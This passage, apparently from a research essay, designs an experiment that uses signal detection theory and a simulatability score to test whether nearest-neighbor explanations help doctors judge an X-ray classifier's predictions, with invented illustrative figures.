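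Every group should judge the same images with the same predicted labels. Joint training produces a new classifier, so the researchers would have to use images for which the new and original classifiers predict the same label, including some that both get wrong. About 10% of the predictions should be wrong, as in the invented example. If each doctor judged 60 images, six would have wrong labels, so a group of 50 doctors would give 300 judgments of wrong predictions.

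Other doctors, who do not see the predictions, would say whether each neighbor looks like the query. Their answers would give the two shares needed for the likelihood ratio, and so show how much to trust a look-alike.

To analyze the decisions, researchers could use signal detection theory, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for AI advice in general. Let H be the share of right predictions that people accept and F the share of wrong predictions that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

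d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. A lower c means that they are more inclined to accept any prediction. Three invented results show the difference:

| Result | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbors | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Neighbors that only persuade | 90% | 67% | 0.84 | −0.86 |
| Neighbors that help people judge | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | −0.26 |

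The persuasive neighbors make people accept more predictions, both right and wrong, without improving their judgment. If 90% of predictions were right, average accuracy would still rise from 77% to 84%.

A higher d′ is not enough to call the neighbors trustworthy, because Jacovi and Goldberg's meaningless highlights would raise it too. The experiment must also test whether people learn what the classifier relies on. After seeing a prediction, doctors could guess what label the classifier would give to the same X-ray with the tag added or removed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score this kind of task with the normalized simulatability gain:

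(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If neighbors raise the accuracy of these guesses from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.10/0.40 = 25%. Mayne and colleagues used this measure on written explanations from 18 language models and had other language models do the guessing. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even when the other models were stronger. This is a reason to expect a second model's neighbors to help less than the model's own, although doctors looking at images may respond differently.

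If human-aligned neighbors lower c but leave d′ unchanged, they only persuade. If they raise d′ but not the simulatability gain, they help people check answers without showing how the classifier works, which is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument. The experiment would support calling the neighbors trustworthy only if both d′ and the simulatability gain rise.
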